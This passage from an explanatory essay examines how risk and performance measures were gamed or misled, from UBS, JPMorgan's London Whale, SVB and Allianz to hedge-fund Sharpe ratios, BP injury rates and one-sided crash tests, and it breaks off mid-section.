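UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, wrote off about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, mostly on securities backed by American mortgages. Super senior collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) were the largest source of loss. A CDO pools mortgage securities and divides the claims on them into layers, or tranches. The super senior tranche is at the top and takes losses only after they have wiped out every tranche below it. Rating agencies gave it their best rating, AAA.

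UBS assembled CDOs and sold tranches to investors, but the super senior tranches paid so little interest that they were hard to sell. UBS kept them and bought more from other issuers, until it held about $50 billion. It could make a profit on them because it borrowed cheaply and passed its low borrowing costs on to all its business lines. The margin was so thin that UBS needed a large holding to earn much. If a security earns 0.2% a year more than its funding costs, a desk needs $50 billion of it to make $100 million a year.

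UBS hedged these tranches mainly by buying protection from specialist bond insurers or by using trades called AMPS, according to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008). AMPS covered a whole portfolio, but only against the first 2% to 4% of losses. UBS treated the positions as "VaR neutral", meaning they added nothing to its VaR, and left them out of its key risk reports. The table shows how an AMPS hedge works for a $1 billion holding with protection against the first 3% of losses.

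| Fall in the holding's value | Loss before the hedge | Payment from the hedge | Loss to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 million | $10 million | none |
| 3% | $30 million | $30 million | none |
| 10% | $100 million | $30 million | $70 million |
| 40% | $400 million | $30 million | $370 million |

If the bank's model gives the holding less than a 1% chance of falling by more than 3%, the holding's 99% VaR is zero, although the bank still bears nearly all of a serious loss. The calm price history of AAA securities could easily produce such an estimate. UBS eventually wrote off $21.7 billion on its super senior CDOs, or about 43% of the $50 billion.

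Each AMPS trade made UBS slightly safer, unlike the options trade that Daníelsson describes, in which a bank lowers its VaR by making its worst losses larger. The harm came from how much the desk then accumulated. The hedged positions used none of its VaR limit, most business lines had no ceiling on the nominal amount they could hold, and the AAA rating kept the regulatory capital requirement small. The desk could therefore keep adding to its holding, much as the trader in the worked bet could take it ten times.

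The bond insurers' protection had a different weakness, which UBS did not allow for. An insurer that has promised to cover losses on CDOs is more likely to fail when CDOs lose value. UBS's top executives managed risk mainly through stress tests, but the bank based these on historical statistics and discarded harsher assumptions as unrealistic. The tests were a weak check on VaR because both relied on the same optimistic view of AAA securities.

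UBS's research analysts published plenty of evidence that the subprime mortgage market was getting worse, though they did not expect AAA securities to suffer. Internal auditors told a risk committee that the lower tranches of a CDO could disappear quickly in a falling market. The committee asked for a closer look at the investment bank's positions, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun. Senior managers never saw the total exposure, because the reports they received left out anything that UBS regarded as hedged.

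A limit on the size of the balance sheet would have counted the super senior tranches regardless of their rating or VaR. UBS managers had discussed such a limit since 2005, but the risk committee turned it down for the time being in March 2007. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission accepted that decision as a legitimate business judgment. Meanwhile, the teams dealing in mortgage securities and CDOs were asking for higher risk limits, according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a trade press account of the bank's 2008 shareholder report.

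The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that managers had deliberately damaged the bank or knowingly taken incalculable risks just to earn a bonus. The timing supports this, because the investment bank was still adding super senior tranches in the second quarter of 2007, when anyone who understood the danger would have been trying to sell. The finding depends partly on UBS's own inquiry, which the bank's general counsel and internal auditors prepared with help from outside law firms, according to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*.

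Incentives can influence even an honest belief. The desk needed a large holding to make money, and treating a thin hedge as complete allowed it to have one. Nobody there had much reason to ask what would happen once losses passed 4%.

### JPMorgan: a new model that halved the figure

JPMorgan, where Dennis Weatherstone's daily report had helped make VaR popular, lost about $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies will default. Its Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested deposits the bank had not lent out, held the positions. Newspapers called one of the traders the "London Whale" because his positions were so large. A task force of the bank's managers reported on the losses in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations did so in March.

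In December 2011, the bank told the CIO to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank needs. The simplest way would have been to sell some positions, but the Senate investigators found that the traders instead bought more derivatives that were supposed to offset the ones they already had. The portfolio's net notional size grew from about $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March 2012.

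In January this growth pushed the CIO's VaR over its limit and the whole bank's VaR over its $125 million limit for four days in a row. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million. The CIO then switched to a new VaR model, starting with the figures for 27 January.

| One-day VaR of the CIO, at 95% confidence | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
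| 27 January 2012 | $132 million | $66 million |
| Average for the first quarter of 2012 | $129 million | $67 million |

The CIO got back within its limits without selling anything, and its traders kept buying. JPMorgan published the $67 million average in April, then returned to the old model in May and revised the figure to $129 million. The Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* notes the concern that the change may have kept investors from learning enough about the risks.

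Part of the reduction came from a mistake. The new model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff had to copy and paste data from one to another by hand. As Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports, one formula contained an error that lowered VaR. The formula was meant to calculate how much a rate had changed, relative to the average of its old and new values, but it divided by their sum:

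intended: (new − old) / [(new + old) / 2]

actual: (new − old) / (new + old)

If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the intended formula gives a change of 9.5% and the actual one gives 4.8%. The actual formula halved every change it calculated, so the market looked half as volatile as it was. The task force found that the model's designer had never built a VaR model before and had too little support.

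It is harder to establish whether the CIO wanted the new model because it gave a lower figure. The innocent explanation is that its staff thought the old model was too conservative, had started work on a replacement in 2011, and needed one that met new Basel rules. But the CIO also pressed the bank's model reviewers to finish quickly while it was over its limit, and internal messages in January already described the new model as the solution to the breach. The error in the formula was probably an honest mistake, but the limit may have affected how long it went uncorrected, because an error that doubled VaR would have caused a breach and prompted a search for the cause.

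Other risk measures did indicate danger. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's risk limits and warning levels between January and April 2012. In late February, a broader measure, which estimated how much the portfolio could lose over a year in extreme conditions, reached $6.3 billion. A risk manager at the CIO dismissed the result as "garbage". The actual loss turned out to be very close to that figure, though partly by luck, since such a measure estimates a bad case rather than forecasting the loss.

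The people who should have acted on these warnings were poorly placed to do so. Some of the CIO's risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the traders, its risk committee met infrequently, and its chief risk officer was new to the job. JPMorgan's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) concedes that the CIO's "judgment, execution and escalation" were poor in the first quarter.

On 10 May 2012, JPMorgan announced a loss of about $2 billion so far in the second quarter. The same day, according to a US Securities and Exchange Commission order against the bank, it declared its disclosure controls effective. JPMorgan later had to restate its first-quarter results because traders had put overly favourable prices on their positions. This was separate from the problems with the VaR model, and a more serious accusation against the people involved.

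The model change probably explains less of the loss than its fame suggests. The final loss was 47 times the old model's VaR of $132 million. A one-day VaR does not account for how long it would take to sell a position, and the CIO's positions in some markets were so large that it could not sell without moving prices against itself. If losses on different days are independent, scaling the $132 million VaR to 100 trading days gives only about $1.3 billion. Under the old model, the CIO would have had to slow down in January or ask openly for a higher limit, but the VaR would still have been small compared with the eventual loss.

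### Silicon Valley Bank: deposits that were supposed to stay

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors in California. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term bonds backed by the US government or its agencies. Such bonds have almost no risk of default, but their prices fall when interest rates rise. At the end of 2022, the bonds that SVB planned to hold to maturity had an average duration of 6.2 years, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. A bond with that duration loses about 6.2% of its value when rates rise by one percentage point.

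SVB had two measures of this risk. Net interest income (NII) is what a bank earns in interest less what it pays, and SVB projected it over the following year. The economic value of equity (EVE) covers the whole life of the bank's assets and debts:

EVE = present value of assets − present value of liabilities

Silicon Valley Bank calculated how far its economic value of equity (EVE) would fall if interest rates suddenly rose, and it set limits on the fall. It exceeded these limits on and off from 2017.

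The result depends heavily on how long the bank assumes customers will leave their deposits at a low rate of interest. The bank has to guess, because customers can withdraw their money at any time. If market rates rise and the deposits stay, this cheap funding becomes more valuable, which offsets part of the loss on the bank's bonds. The longer the bank assumes the deposits will stay, the larger the offset.

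Suppose a bank has assets worth $200 billion with a duration of four years, and deposits worth $180 billion. Its economic value of equity (EVE) is therefore $20 billion, and its limit allows EVE to fall by at most 15% when rates rise by one percentage point.

| After a rise of one percentage point | Deposit duration of 2 years | Deposit duration of 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the value of assets | $8.0 billion | $8.0 billion |
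| Fall in the value of deposits owed | $3.6 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Fall in EVE | $4.4 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Fall as a share of EVE | 22% | 13% |

By adding a year to the duration of its deposits, this bank gets back within its limit while holding exactly the same bonds. SVB made a change of this kind in April 2022. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, part of its April 2023 review of the failure, describes the change as a response to the breaches and as poorly supported. (SVBFG was the bank's parent company.)

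SVB had a consultant's study and some analysis of its own to support lengthening its estimate of deposit duration. But most of its deposits were recent, so it had little data on how long they would stay, and its customers were unlike those of other banks. Rates were also rising fast, which gives depositors a reason to move their money sooner, so the bank should have been considering a shorter estimate.

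At about the same time, SVB was increasing its actual risk. Between March and July 2022 it removed all the hedges that protected it against rising rates, because its managers worried that falling rates would reduce its income. The new assumption brought EVE back within its limit only briefly, because the duration of the bonds kept rising while customers withdrew deposits or moved them into accounts that paid interest.

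SVB did something similar with its liquidity stress test, which estimated whether it could pay its depositors in a crisis. It introduced a stricter test in mid-2022, after criticism from supervisors. At the end of August, the new test showed a shortfall of about $18 billion over 30 days. In October, SVB changed its assumptions about undrawn loans and payments within the day, which lowered its estimated need for cash by about $8 billion and $5 billion respectively. The Federal Reserve found the purpose of these changes unclear, but thought their timing should have worried supervisors.

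SVB also assumed that a large part of the withdrawals in a crisis would happen between days 31 and 90, which kept them out of the 30-day result. Moving them into the first 30 days could have added as much as $27 billion to the projected outflow. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023 alone, and the bank expected to lose over $100 billion more the next day.

Supervisors had anticipated much of this but did little about it. Examiners noticed the EVE breaches in 2020, 2021 and 2022 and responded to the deficiencies they found with advice and spoken comments. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* cites an internal report that also mentioned a breach in late 2021. SVB discussed longer deposit durations with its supervisors in January 2022, and they recorded no concern. They postponed a full examination of the bank's interest-rate risk until the third quarter of 2023. In a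 November 2022 letter to SVB, the Federal Reserve (2022) finally questioned the reliability of the bank's interest-rate model, which had predicted rising income when income was falling.

SVB's full board may not have known about the breaches. The bank's statement of acceptable risk included NII but not EVE, and the limit reports went only to the board's risk committee. Investors had been able to follow both measures for about a decade, but SVB left EVE out of its last annual report without explanation, 14 days before it failed (Bloomberg Tax, *SVB’s 10-K omitted voluntary risk metric it had used for a decade*).

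Kupiec (2023), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, argues that almost all of the supervisors' demands concerned SVB's models, limits and procedures, and that none dealt with its actual liquidity risk. The Fed's own review largely supports him on liquidity. It found that in early 2023 supervisors were still raising concerns about how SVB managed this risk but not about how much of it the bank had. The weakness of that approach is that a bank can soften a better measure after supervisors get it, as SVB did with the stricter stress test.

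The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* notes that SVB tied senior managers' pay to short-term earnings and shareholder returns, with no measure of risk. Selling bonds or adding hedges would have reduced those earnings, while changing a model assumption would not. The managers may still have believed that their depositors were loyal and that rates would soon fall. On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, and it failed two days later.

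### Allianz: figures that no model produced

Allianz Global Investors US, a fund manager owned by the German insurer Allianz, ran a group of funds called Structured Alpha. The funds earned much of their income by selling options, which exposed them to large losses in a crash. The managers told investors that hedges would protect the funds if the market suddenly fell. When it brought charges, the SEC (2022) said that about 114 institutions had invested, including pension funds for teachers and bus drivers.

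The Department of Justice alleged that the promised hedges became more expensive in late 2015, and that the lead manager, Gregoire Tournant, secretly bought cheaper ones that gave much less protection. Buying cheaper hedges is legal, and a fund may have good reasons to do it, but Tournant's investors were paying for more protection than they got.

The managers also altered the risk reports that investors received. SRP (2022), a trade magazine, quotes two examples from the court documents:

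| Figure in the report | Original | Sent to investors |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in a market crash scenario | 42.1505489755747% | 4.1505489755747% |
| Loss on one day | 18.2607085709004% | 9.2607085709004% |

The managers produced the false crash figure by deleting a "2" and leaving the decimal places unchanged. An investor with $100 million in the fund would have expected to lose about $4 million in that scenario, instead of the $42 million actually estimated. Anyone who compared the two versions would have spotted the change at once, but investors saw only the false one. According to The Wealth Advisor, the charges also accused the managers of exaggerating the amount of independent oversight, which would have discouraged investors from checking for themselves.

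The scheme came to light after share prices collapsed in March 2020. Five of the funds lost 49% to 97% of their value in the first quarter. CMRA's *Allianz Structured Alpha*, a page by a consultancy that worked on the litigation, puts investors' losses at about $7 billion. Investors had put in about $11 billion and paid over $550 million in fees, according to the Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *Allianz Agrees to Pay Over $1 Billion to Resolve SEC Charges* (2022).

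The firm pleaded guilty to securities fraud and agreed to pay more than $1 billion to settle the SEC's charges. It and its parent also agreed to pay the victims over $5 billion. Axios' *Allianz settles charges with SEC for $1 billion* (2022) reports that two managers had pleaded guilty by the time of the settlement. Tournant at first blamed the pandemic and called the case against him meritless, but pleaded guilty in 2024.

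### Comparing the four cases

| | Figure people relied on | Why it was too low | Evidence of intent | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | VaR, backed by stress tests | The bank counted thin hedges as complete | The regulator found none | $42.8 billion written off, including $21.7 billion on super senior CDOs |
| JPMorgan | One-day VaR | A new model and a spreadsheet error | Mixed: a strong incentive, but also a genuine mistake | About $6.2 billion |
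| SVB | Projected income, the fall in EVE and a 30-day liquidity test | Longer assumed life for deposits and later withdrawals | The bank chose the assumptions, but may have believed them | $1.8 billion on the sale of securities, then the bank's failure |
| Allianz | Crash losses in reports to investors | Managers altered the results | Guilty pleas | About $7 billion |

At UBS, the danger came from losses that VaR did not cover. JPMorgan and SVB adopted models that produced lower risk figures. Allianz's managers could type in whatever result they wanted, so they did not need to game a measure. None of the four relied mainly on window dressing. With the right documents, an outsider could have reproduced UBS's and SVB's figures. JPMorgan's spreadsheet would also have reproduced its VaR, although not with the formula the designer intended. An outsider could not have reproduced Allianz's loss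 figure of 4.15%, because managers had typed it in place of 42.15%.

This difference affects who could have caught the problem. An auditor could have found the false figures at Allianz and the wrong formula at JPMorgan by checking the arithmetic, without any view about markets. At UBS and SVB, where arithmetic was not the main problem, someone would have had to argue that AAA securities could lose 40% of their value or that loyal depositors would leave in a day, and win the argument against colleagues whose profits depended on assuming the opposite.

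These cases are well known only because they ended badly, so they can't be used to estimate how often gaming leads to disaster. Roughly 150 of the approved model changes that Mariathasan and colleagues counted went in the same direction as JPMorgan's, and few of those can have preceded a loss on that scale. Some may have been improvements, while others may have been just as careless as JPMorgan's but followed by calm markets.

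Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the warnings easier to spot than they were at the time. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission repeatedly qualifies its criticism of UBS with "in hindsight" and "in retrospect", and acknowledges that nearly all other banks, and their supervisors, made the same errors. A report on a single failure also provides no comparison with banks that had less reason to distort their figures.

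We also can't tell how much smaller the losses would have been if the figures had been honest and accurate. The effect is probably clearest for Allianz, since many pension funds would surely have avoided a fund expected to lose 42% in a crash. SVB had ignored breaches of its EVE limit for years before it changed the assumption, so it might well have ignored a larger breach too.

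## Performance data: fund ratios, injury rates and crash ratings

Allianz's managers falsified their reports, but a fund that sells options can look safe for years even if it reports every result honestly. Investors in a hedge fund, a lightly regulated fund for institutions and wealthy people, usually can't see what it owns. They judge it by its past returns, often summarised in the Sharpe ratio (the average return minus the return on a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of the fund's returns). If a fund earns 10% a year on average, a safe asset pays 4% and the standard deviation is 12%, the ratio is 0.5. Institutional Investor's *Risk gets riskier* describes a data service that ranked hedge funds by this ratio, and quotes William Sharpe, the economist who invented the ratio, calling it "oversold". A manager who wants a high rank has a reason to raise the ratio even if doing so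 doesn't benefit investors.

### A fund that only sells insurance

In *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, Lo (2001) invented a fund called Capital Decimation Partners and used actual market prices to calculate what it would have earned from 1992 to 1999.

| January 1992 to December 1999 | Imaginary fund | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Monthly standard deviation | 5.8% | 3.6% |
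| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Months with a loss | 6 of 96 | 36 of 96 |
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |

A $10 million investment would have grown to $282 million, compared with $47 million in the S&P 500. Yet the strategy needs no skill. Each month the fund sells put options on the index that expire within three months and have a strike price about 7% below the index's current level. It keeps the premium if the market doesn't fall that far.

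The fund makes its first trade on 20 December 1991, with $10 million of capital and the index at 387. It sells 2,300 puts with an agreed level of 360 and collects about $1.06 million. By mid-January the index has risen to 419, the puts have lost most of their value and the fund is up 8.1%. The next table shows what this trade would have cost if the index had fallen by the time the puts expired in March.

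| Fall in the index at expiry | Payment to the buyers | Result for the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 7% | none | gain of $1.1 million |
| 10% | $2.7 million | loss of $1.6 million |
| 15% | $7.1 million | loss of $6.1 million |
| 20% | $11.6 million | loss of $10.5 million |

So a fall of 20% would have cost the fund more than all its capital. American shares fell by about that much in one day in October 1987. Neither the record nor the Sharpe ratio shows this danger, because nothing similar happened between 1992 and 1999. The fund's loss of about 32% in August and September 1998, when the index lost 14%, was a hint. But the fund gained 27% and 23% in the next two months and finished the year up 87%. In its worst calendar year, it gained 22%.

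Luck can also produce an impressive ratio. Lo calculates that if 30 funds have no skill, the best of them will show a ratio of about 2 on average in a single year. Over eight years the same calculation gives only about 0.7, so a ratio of 1.94 over that period would be hard to attribute to chance. Investors would correctly conclude that the fund was doing something systematic, but they would probably mistake it for skill.

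An investor who saw the fund's positions would spot this strategy at once, so Lo also describes a second fund that holds no options. It buys more of a stock as the price falls and sells as the price rises, in amounts that produce the same result as selling a put. In one example, it holds about 7,000 shares when the price is $40 and 33,000 when it is $36.50. An investor who saw these trades would probably think the manager was looking for bargains, especially if the fund did the same with 500 different stocks.

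Lo doesn't object to selling insurance against disasters. Reinsurers do so, but they know what they might lose and hold reserves against it. He says unscrupulous managers are known to sell such puts to build a record quickly, which would be gaming. A manager who honestly thought a crash was unlikely would have the same record, and then the ratio would just be a poor proxy. We can't distinguish the two from returns alone, or infer from an imaginary fund how many real ones follow the strategy.

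### Raising the ratio, and a score that resists it

There are easier ways to improve a Sharpe ratio. *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2007) shows that gaming can substantially change the popular performance measures even when trading is expensive. *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data* (Rácz, 2019) explains several of the methods.

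A fund manager whose assets rarely trade has some freedom in valuing them, and can use it to smooth the reported returns. Suppose a fund's returns above the safe rate alternate between 6% and −4% a month. If the manager reports 2% and 0% instead, the average is still 1%, but the standard deviation falls from 5% to 1% and the Sharpe ratio is five times as high.

Other methods involve real trades. A manager who has been lucky early in the year can protect the ratio by moving everything into safe assets. Suppose that for six months a fund has beaten the safe rate by 2% a month with a standard deviation of 2%, although its true long-run average is only 0.2%. If the manager changes nothing, the annualised ratio for the full year will probably be about 1.7. Moving into safe assets raises it to 2.0, even though investors might prefer to keep some shares. Rácz says that the standard deviation will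 be close to zero, but the lucky months still count towards it, so the ratio improves less than that implies. A fund that holds safe assets and sells one option a month can do better still. If the premiums are steady and none of the options pays out, the fund has a positive return with no volatility, and so an infinite ratio.

Goetzmann and colleagues therefore ask what a measure must be like if a manager without information or skill is to have no way of raising it. Rácz lists their four conditions:

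- The measure gives each fund a single score, so that investors can rank funds.
- The score depends on percentage returns and not on the size of the fund.
- A manager without special information can't expect to raise the score by departing from the benchmark, such as a market index, but an informed manager can.
- The measure is consistent with the standard theory of how markets set prices.

To meet them, the score has to rise with returns, give extra weight to losses and treat each period separately, so that a manager can't gain by reacting to earlier results. This leads to the formula:

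Θ = 1 / [(1 − ρ) × Δt] × ln{ (1/T) × sum over t of [(1 + r_t) / (1 + f_t)]^(1 − ρ) }

Here r_t is the fund's return in period t, f_t is the safe return, T is the number of periods and Δt is the length of each period in years. ρ measures how strongly investors dislike risk, and researchers usually set it between 2 and 4. Θ is the annual return above the safe rate that a riskless fund would need to be as attractive as the fund being scored.

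Suppose a fund beats the safe rate by 1% in each of 59 months and falls 50% behind it in the sixtieth. Its investors finish with about 10% less than they would have had in safe assets, but the fund's annual Sharpe ratio is still positive, at 0.08. With ρ = 3, Θ is −18%. The formula for Θ raises each month's growth relative to the safe asset to the power of −2, so the month with the 50% loss counts about four times as much as a normal one. A month with a 90% loss would count about 100 times as much.

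This is a large improvement, but after 59 months the same fund has a Θ of +12%, as would a skilled manager with the same returns. "Manipulation-proof" means that an unskilled manager can't raise the score on average across all possible outcomes. Investors see only one history, and if a strategy's losses are very rare, that history usually won't include any. The choice of ρ also matters, since investors differ in how much they dislike risk.

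Returns that look too good can be a warning. Rácz describes a "doubt ratio" devised by Brown and colleagues. It is roughly twice the average monthly return above the safe rate, divided by the variance, plus one. A fund that beats the safe rate by 0.5% a month with a standard deviation of 4% has a doubt ratio of about 7. A fund that beats it by 1% with a standard deviation of 1% has a ratio of about 200, which would make sense only if its investors were absurdly afraid of risk. Brown and colleagues flagged 34 of 1,710 hedge funds, or 2%, and other statistical tests also found 27 of the 34 suspicious. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all the tests use the same reported returns. Some steady funds may also be honest, since 11 of the 27 invested in other funds, which tends to make returns smoother.

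### Why a fee contract can't separate skill from hidden risk

Hedge fund managers typically receive 2% of the fund each year and 20% of returns above a benchmark. Foster and Young (2007) argue in *The Hedge Fund Game* that it is extremely difficult to design a contract that attracts only skilled managers, because a manager with no skill can copy another fund's returns without knowing how it makes them.

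Suppose a skilled manager beats a safe asset by 10% every year. An imitator with $100 million sells options that together pay out $110 million if some event happens before they expire. The options sell for 9.1 cents per dollar of payout, so the imitator collects $10 million, and the fund now has the $110 million needed to cover the payout. Foster and Young show that the imitator can choose such an event with a true probability of at most 9.1%. There is therefore at least a 90.9% chance that the options expire worthless and the fund gains 10%, but if the event happens, the fund loses everything.

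If the imitator wants to multiply the fund by x₁ in the first year, x₂ in the second and so on, relative to the benchmark, the general result is:

chance of success ≥ 1 / (x₁ × x₂ × ... × x_T)

For 10% a year over ten years, this comes to 38.6%. Until the fund collapses, its record is identical to the skilled manager's, so it earns the same fees and attracts as much new money.

With a safe return of 5% and the usual fees, the imitator can expect to earn more than $40 million over the ten years while adding no value. The 2008 version of the paper gives the skilled manager over $80 million, but it seems to apply a fee calculated on the fund's value at the start of the year to its larger value at the end. Correcting this gives about $42 million for the imitator and $74 million for the skilled manager.

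Foster and Young then consider the usual remedies. One is the "high-water mark" in many contracts, which allows a bonus only when the fund passes its previous peak. The imitator still collects bonuses, since the fund reaches a new peak every year until it collapses.

Investors could also hold back the bonus until the end of the ten years. Foster and Young put its expected value at $43.3 million, but that appears to be the bonus if the fund survives. After allowing for the 61% chance that it doesn't, the expected bonus is about $17 million, or $10 million in today's money, plus the annual management fees. Delaying the bonus therefore deters imitators more than Foster and Young suggest, though probably not enough.

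Requiring managers to invest their own money in the fund doesn't help either if they care only about their average wealth. The options are fairly priced, so the imitator's own stake has the same expected value as an investment in the benchmark. A manager who dislikes the risk may be able to offset it with private trades.

A penalty for losses looks more promising. Suppose the manager must deposit $10 million, which investors keep if the fund collapses. Measured relative to the safe asset, a skilled manager could have turned that $10 million into $25.9 million over ten years, so they will accept the contract only for a fee above $15.9 million. The imitator has a 38.6% chance of earning the fee and a 61.4% chance of losing the deposit, and will accept if:

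0.386 × fee > 0.614 × $10 million

This also gives a fee above $15.9 million. Any penalty large enough to keep out the imitator therefore keeps out the skilled manager too.

The argument depends on the assumption that managers care only about average earnings and that skilled ones can invest their own money as profitably as their clients'. Many managers would hate to run a fund with a 61% chance of collapse. Foster and Young answer that an imitator could spread the risk by running several funds under separate names. They also admit that an auditor who discovered the simple version of the strategy might not be fooled, though a manager could disguise the strategy.

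Investors fare much the same whether the imitator is a fraud or sincerely believes in their own talent. Foster and Young cite Agarwal and Naik's finding that many share-based hedge funds have returns resembling those from selling puts, but add that this doesn't prove the managers do it consciously. If investors can't tell skilled managers from unskilled ones, the unskilled could flood in and drive out the skilled. *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* concludes in its published abstract that no pay contract can separate the two kinds of manager by their returns alone, and that investors also need to know about positions and strategies.

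Another abstract of the same article, *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010), contrasts this with performance measures, some of which can't be manipulated. The two results are consistent because a score can fall as far as the loss warrants, while a manager can't lose more than they have put at stake, so a good measure isn't enough to make a good pay contract.

### Small losses and large Decembers

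Evidence from actual returns is less dramatic. Bollen and Pool (2009), in *Do Hedge Fund Managers Misreport Returns?*, pooled the monthly returns of many funds and counted how often each size of return occurred. They had more than 215,000 observations from 1994 to 2005, according to Vanderbilt University's *Hedge fund study reveals distorted reporting* (2008). Small gains far outnumbered small losses, although one would expect the frequencies to change smoothly around zero, with months of +0.1% only slightly more common than months of −0.1%.

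The innocent explanations don't fit the evidence very well. The gap was present both in funds that had closed and in those still operating, so it probably wasn't caused by poor funds disappearing from the database. It vanished in the three months before an audit, when managers who were good at avoiding small losses should still have avoided them. It also vanished when Bollen and Pool measured returns over two months at a time, as we'd expect if a manager turned a loss of 0.2% into a gain of 0.1% and had to take 0.3% off the next month's return.

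This looks like gaming, at least in part. But valuing assets without a market price takes some judgment, and honest managers may do it more carefully before an audit without having meant to mislead anyone earlier. The scale is also unclear. InvestmentNews' *Hedge fund fudging scrutinized* says that about 10% of the firms had distorted returns, while another report applies the 10% to returns rather than firms. A markup of 0.3% does little direct harm, but the greater concern for investors is that a manager willing to hide a small loss may also hide a large one.

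A related pattern appears at the end of the year, when many funds calculate their bonuses. *Why is Santa so kind to hedge funds?*, an early version of the research by Agarwal, Daniel and Naik, found that average returns in December were two and a half times the average for other months.

Returns may rise in December because markets do well or because funds take more risk then. The published version, *Do Hedge Funds Manage Their Reported Returns?* (Agarwal, Daniel and Naik, 2011), therefore controls for risk and compares different kinds of fund. The December rise was larger among funds whose managers had more to gain from high returns and more opportunity to inflate them. A general market rise wouldn't easily explain that difference. Honest revaluation might explain some of it, because funds with hard-to-value assets have more opportunity to inflate returns and might also revalue those assets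 at the end of the year.

CFA Institute (2012) describes two ways to produce a high December return. A manager can slightly understate returns earlier in the year and keep the difference in reserve for a bad month. If no bad month comes, the manager adds the reserve to December's return. A manager can also buy more of the fund's existing holdings in the last days of December to push up their prices, which then fall back in January. Agarwal and colleagues found strong evidence that managers keep reserves but only weak evidence that they push up prices in December.

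Buying at the end of December raises the year's return and possibly the bonus, much as window dressing improves a bank's year-end ratio. Reserves only move returns from one month to another, so they protect the manager against a bad end to the year without raising the annual total. An investor who leaves in October, while returns are held in reserve, receives too little for their share of the fund.

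This research can be reconciled with Bollen and Pool's finding that managers seemed to behave better before audits. Auditors commonly examine year-end accounts, but they could approve figures raised by either releasing reserves or late buying, because releasing a reserve in December brings the fund's value back to what it should have been, and late buying changes the actual market price.

### Injury rates at BP's refineries

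On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. BP then set up an independent panel under the former US secretary of state James Baker to review safety at its five American refineries. The panel reported in January 2007 that BP had relied mainly on personal injury rates to judge process safety, meaning the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions. Injury rates had been improving, and BP mistook this for a sign that process safety was acceptable.

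Most recorded injuries at a refinery come from falls, vehicles and tools. Boots, gloves and driving rules can prevent many of them, but they don't stop a tower from overfilling with petrol, which is roughly what happened at Texas City. If a refinery goes decades between explosions, nearly all of its annual injury rates will include no explosion injuries, however badly it maintains its equipment. In this respect the injury rate resembles the record of Lo's imaginary fund.

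The Baker Panel's evidence suggests that BP's injury rate was a poor measure of explosion risk, rather than that it was gamed. The rate may well have been accurate, and workers may really have been falling less often. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, found that the refinery's bonus scheme also measured safety by the injury rate, so managers had a reason to concentrate on it. But the rate would have given the same false security even if every injury had been reported.

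The panel said that BP was not unusual in relying on injury rates, and that the company collected some information about process safety but failed to understand or accept what it implied. The panel was asked to examine BP's safety culture and oversight, not the cause of the explosion, so its report can't show that a better measure would have prevented the explosion.

Injury rates have a further weakness even as a measure of ordinary injuries. American firms usually calculate a total recordable incident rate:

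rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 / hours worked

The 200,000 hours are roughly a year's work for 100 people, so a firm with 500 workers and a true rate of 1.0 expects five injuries a year. If injuries happen independently, the firm will have between two and nine in about 93% of years, giving a reported rate between 0.4 and 1.8. In about one year in four it will have three or fewer, and its reported rate will be at least 40% below the true rate with no change in safety.

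*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Matthew Hallowell and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 17 years of records covering 3.2 trillion hours of work and concluded that 96% to 98% of the variation in the injury rate was random. It also found no discernible relationship between the rate and deaths. A firm that pays bonuses or awards contracts based on one year's injury rate may therefore be rewarding little more than luck.

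This is noise rather than gaming, though noise can make gaming easier. When a firm expects only five injuries, persuading one worker not to report an injury lowers the rate by 0.2, and nobody looking at the total would find the drop suspicious. The result means that most firms have too few injuries in a year for anyone to tell from the rate which firms are safer. It doesn't mean that accidents have no causes or that all firms are equally safe.

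### Crash tests on one side of the car

Car makers work towards crash-test ratings from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. The institute rates cars good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In 2012 it introduced a test in which only the outer quarter of a car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. The impact misses much of the car's main crash structure, and many cars did badly. Makers then strengthened their cars, and ratings improved.

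In 2016 the Institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all rated good on the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating. Three others would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The RAV4's passenger compartment caved in 13 inches more than it had on the driver's side.

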